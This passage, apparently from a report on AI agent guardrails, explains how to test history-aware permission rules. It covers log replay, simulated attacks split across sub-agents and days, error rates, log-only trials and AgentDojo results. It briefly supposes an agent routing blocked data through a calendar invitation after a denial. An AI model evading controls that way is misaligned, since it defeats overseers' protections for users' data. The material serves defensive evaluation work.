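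1. Label each event with its time, task, originating request, principal and effect class.
2. Add simulated attacks that split a harmful combination across sub-agents, tasks, requests and days.
3. Have reviewers mark each action as harmful or legitimate without knowing how any scope would treat it.
4. Replay the log under task, request and principal scope and several rolling windows, without changing the rule's wording.
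5. For each scope, calculate the two error rates and plot them against each other.

missed harm rate = harmful actions allowed ÷ all harmful actions

false block rate = legitimate actions denied ÷ all legitimate actions

Request scope produces no errors under rule N in Dana's example, but a realistic log would also contain leaks through notes that several requests share.

Each rule needs its own graph because a wider history makes rule N stricter but makes a simple approval gate more permissive. A graph that combined the two could hide both effects.

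The test would need many attacks. If a scope misses none of 30 independent attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, since the upper 95% limit is, as a rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of cases. False blocks come in clusters, because one read may block all of a person's outside emails for a day. The analysis should therefore treat each person or day as a unit and report both how many tasks were disrupted and how many calls were denied.

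### Log-only trials and their limits

A log-only trial can provide realistic data without interrupting work. With AWS's log-only mode, a company could run copies of rule N with windows of one, six and 24 hours and compare what each would have blocked. AWS also records how long each temporal evaluation takes, so the company could measure the delay on real traffic.

AWS can't compare all the scopes this way because its temporal policies share one session's history. To compare them all, the company would have to keep its own logs and replay them elsewhere. Reviewers would also have to examine a sample of the allowed calls, since a list of proposed denials leaves out harmful calls that the rule would allow. A log-only rule blocks nothing during the trial, so existing safeguards should stay active.

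Neither log-only trials nor replay can show what an agent would do after a denial. If rule N blocked an email to an outside address, the agent might ask Dana for help, give up or try to send the same data in a calendar invitation, but the log shows only what happened when the email went through.

Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs, so they had to assume what would happen after a block. After the first block, they counted the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed. A live agent might instead recover and finish the task, or find another way to carry out the attack. On GPT-4o's runs, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced attack success from 47.7% to 11.1%, while utility without attacks fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. The contracts used AgentDojo's reference solutions to identify legitimate recipients, which a company wouldn't have for new tasks.

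In the live test's healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after a denial, even though it received an explanation and could have retried.

For running totals, even the history becomes uncertain after the first denial in a replay. If the replay denies a $2,000 refund, the agent might have requested $1,000 instead, which would change every later total. The company should therefore use replay to narrow down the choices. It should then randomly assign complete multi-day workloads to different scopes in a test environment and let the agents continue after each denial.
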